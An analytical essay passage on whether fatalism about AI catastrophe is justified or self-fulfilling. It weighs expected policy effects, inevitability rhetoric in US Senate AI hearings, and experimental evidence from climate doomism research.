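Policies can also do harm, for instance by concentrating power or provoking a backlash. Suppose that when the outcome is open, a policy has a 60% chance of cutting the risk by 5 percentage points and a 40% chance of raising it by 10. On average it raises the risk by one point, so nobody should adopt it, whatever *f* is. A high *f* shrinks both the expected harm and the expected benefit, but it doesn't make a bad policy good. The belief that we are probably doomed therefore doesn't justify trying policies regardless of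 their risks, any more than it justifies doing nothing.

A government also has to consider what else it could do with the money. If the same spending would cut the risk of an equally deadly pandemic by a full percentage point, preventing the pandemic should come first.

The formula is less helpful to individuals. A campaigner who contributed a millionth of the policy's effect could claim to have saved 40 lives on average. But the claim depends on a probability of five in a billion, which nobody can estimate reliably.

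### Predictions that help to come true

The calculation treats *f* as fixed, but it depends partly on what people believe. In the first stag hunt described earlier, a country races if it is less than 57% sure that its rival will hold back. Suppose its leaders are fairly confident of this at first, but then everyone they trust tells them nobody can stop the race. Their confidence falls below 57%, and they start racing. The rival notices and does the same. The prediction has come true because people believed it, even though neither country has changed its mind about the danger.

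In *On Inevitability*, Borretti describes something similar among people who work on AI. An executive who thinks superintelligence is coming regardless concludes that his company had better build it first. A national security official concludes that the United States has to beat China to it. Safety researchers rush to make it safe in time and don't consider trying to stop it. Borretti offers no data, but his account of the executives matches the reasons AI companies have given for withdrawing unilateral promises.

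Lawmakers can reason in the same way. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) is a thematic analysis of 15 hours of testimony from six hearings on AI oversight, held by a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee in 2023 and 2024. Leach found three ideas that industry witnesses often put forward and senators took up: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies must develop it to protect American values.

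William Dally, the chief scientist of Nvidia, told the senators that the "AI genie is already out of the bottle", because AI algorithms are public and anyone can send software across the world at the press of a button. Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Sam Altman of OpenAI talked as if his company had to build AI and could choose only whether to release its systems gradually, so that people had time to adjust, or to build something very powerful in secret and release it all at once. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen."

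Blumenthal made that remark at a hearing where two of the three witnesses, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed a public letter calling for a pause. As chair of a subcommittee on technology law, he also had some influence over whether Congress would consider one, so his forecast was partly about what he and his colleagues would do. Dally's argument has a different weakness, which is that it applies to software but not to the chips his own company designs.

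Leach also notices a contradiction in what industry witnesses told the Senate. They described AI as unstoppable but warned that heavy regulation would hold it back. Both claims can be true only if regulation would slow AI without stopping it, or would stop it in America but not elsewhere, and in either case regulation would have some effect.

Her study shows that people used inevitability as an argument against limits, but not how much difference the argument made. She quotes representative passages and doesn't count how often each theme came up. (The paper gives the number of witnesses as 21 in one place and 16 in another.) The senators might have rejected a pause anyway, because they wanted the benefits or feared China. Blumenthal compared AI to a gold rush with too few law enforcers, which sounds like a complaint about the lack of rules, and he didn't conclude that the government should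 do nothing.

Opponents of regulation are not the only people who talk of inevitability. Oldenburg and Papyshev compared one text from each of three camps, represented by MIRI, Marc Andreessen and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). They examined how each text describes the future, society, technology and people's power to change course. DAIR, which is mainly concerned with the harm AI already does to marginalised people, rejects the idea that technology has a course of its own and says that refusing to build something can be the right choice. Oldenburg and Papyshev still find a kind of determinism in its view that AI will keep reinforcing inequality unless communities organise against it.

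They conclude that each of the three camps treats the future as fixed unless people adopt its remedy. Three texts can't show how common this is, but they show that people use the language of inevitability to demand action as well as to discourage it. Kennedy's warning about nuclear weapons had the same conditional form. A forecast without such a condition gives its audience no action to take.

Governments use this language too. Oldenburg and Papyshev cite a study by Bareis and Katzenbach, which found that policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany all presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. Bareis and Katzenbach think such promises make it hard for countries to change course, because a government that has invested heavily in AI needs the investment to pay off. But Oldenburg and Papyshev admit that they don't know how these ideas reach policymakers.

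### Does fatalism make people give up?

Researchers have hardly tested whether people who think AI policy is useless are less willing to support it, though it seems obvious that they would be. Surveys usually measure other things. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), for example, uses a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans to study how trust and perceived risk relate to support for slowing AI development or banning some advanced AI.

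Pessimism about AI doesn't seem to make Americans indifferent. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, which reports a survey of 1,330 US citizens in February and March 2026, describes broad pessimism about AI and a belief, shared by both parties, that the government has done too little to regulate it. The survey also found that 49% opposed new data centres in their area, while 21% supported them. Many of the people who expect bad things from AI evidently think the government could do something about it.

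There is more research on climate change, where "doomism" means the belief that it is too late to act and that apocalyptic breakdown is inevitable. *I have no future*, a commentary in an academic journal, calls doomism dangerous because it leads to despair, which undermines action. That is plausible, but the experimental evidence is less clear.

The largest of these studies tested gloomy messages rather than fatalism itself. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, gave 59,440 people in 63 countries one of 11 interventions or, as a control, a passage of literature. One intervention, meant to arouse negative emotions about climate change, made people 12.1% more willing to share climate information on social media, the largest gain of the 11. Members of the team wrote in *Scientific American* that the intervention had no effect on support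 for climate policy.

The gloomy message also seemed to make people less willing to work. Participants could do up to eight pages of a tedious number-checking task, and the researchers paid to have a tree planted for every page completed. People who had received the message completed fewer pages than the control group. This may be partly because they had less time left, since the interventions that reduced tree planting were also the longest. But some of the reductions remained when the researchers adjusted for time.

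Other experiments have found no effect in either direction. Rodon, Guinjoan and Estruch-Garcia (2026), in *The Limits of Alarm*, described possible future climates to people in two surveys in Spain. The descriptions didn't significantly change support for publicly funded climate measures or people's willingness to pay for them.

A current American project, *Misperceptions, Climate Change, and Policy Support* (Bilén, Sundemo and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to the question. The researchers began by asking whether people who think collapse is inevitable would give up on policy or demand extreme measures. They surveyed more than 10,000 adults in late 2025 and classed people as "doomers" if they thought scientific projections implied worsening climate impacts along with a large fall in population or income per head by 2100. In the mainstream scenario the researchers use for comparison, both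 population and income per head rise.

*Climate Doom and Policy Support* (Bilén, Sundemo and Löfgren, 2025) describes a preregistered experiment in which some people read about the projected impacts of climate change, and others also read projections of economic and population growth. The researchers predicted that the second group would become more supportive of moderate policies and less supportive of extreme ones, such as bans on fossil fuels. If they are right, gloom about the future makes people more radical rather than more passive. In February 2026 they had only very preliminary findings, from about 6,000 people.

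Even this project measures how bad people expect the future to be, not whether they think policy can change it. Bilén and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which about 60% of people in rich countries thought climate change would probably cause human extinction if nobody did anything to limit it. Their pessimism was conditional on inaction, so it wasn't fatalism. The evidence so far suggests that pessimism encourages low-effort gestures and may discourage actions that take more effort, but it doesn't show how fatalism about AI affects people.

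### Useful beliefs and true ones

A fatalist can accept that his view does harm and reply that this doesn't make it false. A doctor shouldn't change a dying patient's diagnosis because it upsets the patient. The fatalist's reply is a good one to anyone who rejects fatalism only because it is discouraging.

It also fits what people in the AI debate disagree about. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to break arguments from the Lex Fridman podcast into their premises. They found that optimists and pessimists about existential risk disagreed mostly about forecasts and causes, rather than about values. Evidence can in principle settle questions about forecasts and causes, and that evidence doesn't include how a belief makes people feel.

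But the comparison with a diagnosis fails where the outcome depends on what people expect. A country may well race because its leaders predict that others will, whereas a doctor's prediction doesn't make a tumour grow. The fatalist can still say that leaders expect a race and that nobody will persuade them otherwise in time. He then has to defend that forecast about persuasion, and his own predictions help make persuasion harder if anyone listens to them.

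False hope can do harm too. In the podcast, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He argues that such control would require the most complex software ever written to run without a single bug for a century or more, while modifying itself and facing malicious users, with no second chance after a failure. If he is right, people who spend their careers looking for guaranteed control are wasting their time, and may be reassuring everyone else while the danger grows.

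Yampolskiy's argument shows only that nobody can guarantee permanent safety, so the odds of staying safe for a long period could still be good. It is also an argument against building superintelligence. Borretti argues against building it on similar grounds. He thinks that once AI can do every job, no law or institution will protect people whom the economy no longer needs. But he says researchers who assume superintelligence is inevitable keep looking for a solution because the only alternative they see is death. He grants that this is probably rational if their premise is true. He thinks their fatalism about whether AI will be built gives them a hope that misdirects their effort.

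The charge of false hope is therefore a reason to move effort from one policy to another, because *f* differs between policies. Suppose someone is 99% sure that alignment research will make no difference and 90% sure that a treaty will make none, and that either would cut the risk by 5 points if she is wrong. The expected reduction in risk is 0.05 points for the research and 0.5 points for the treaty, so she should work on the treaty if both take the same effort. She would have a reason to give up altogether only if *f* were so close to 100% for every policy that none was worth the effort.
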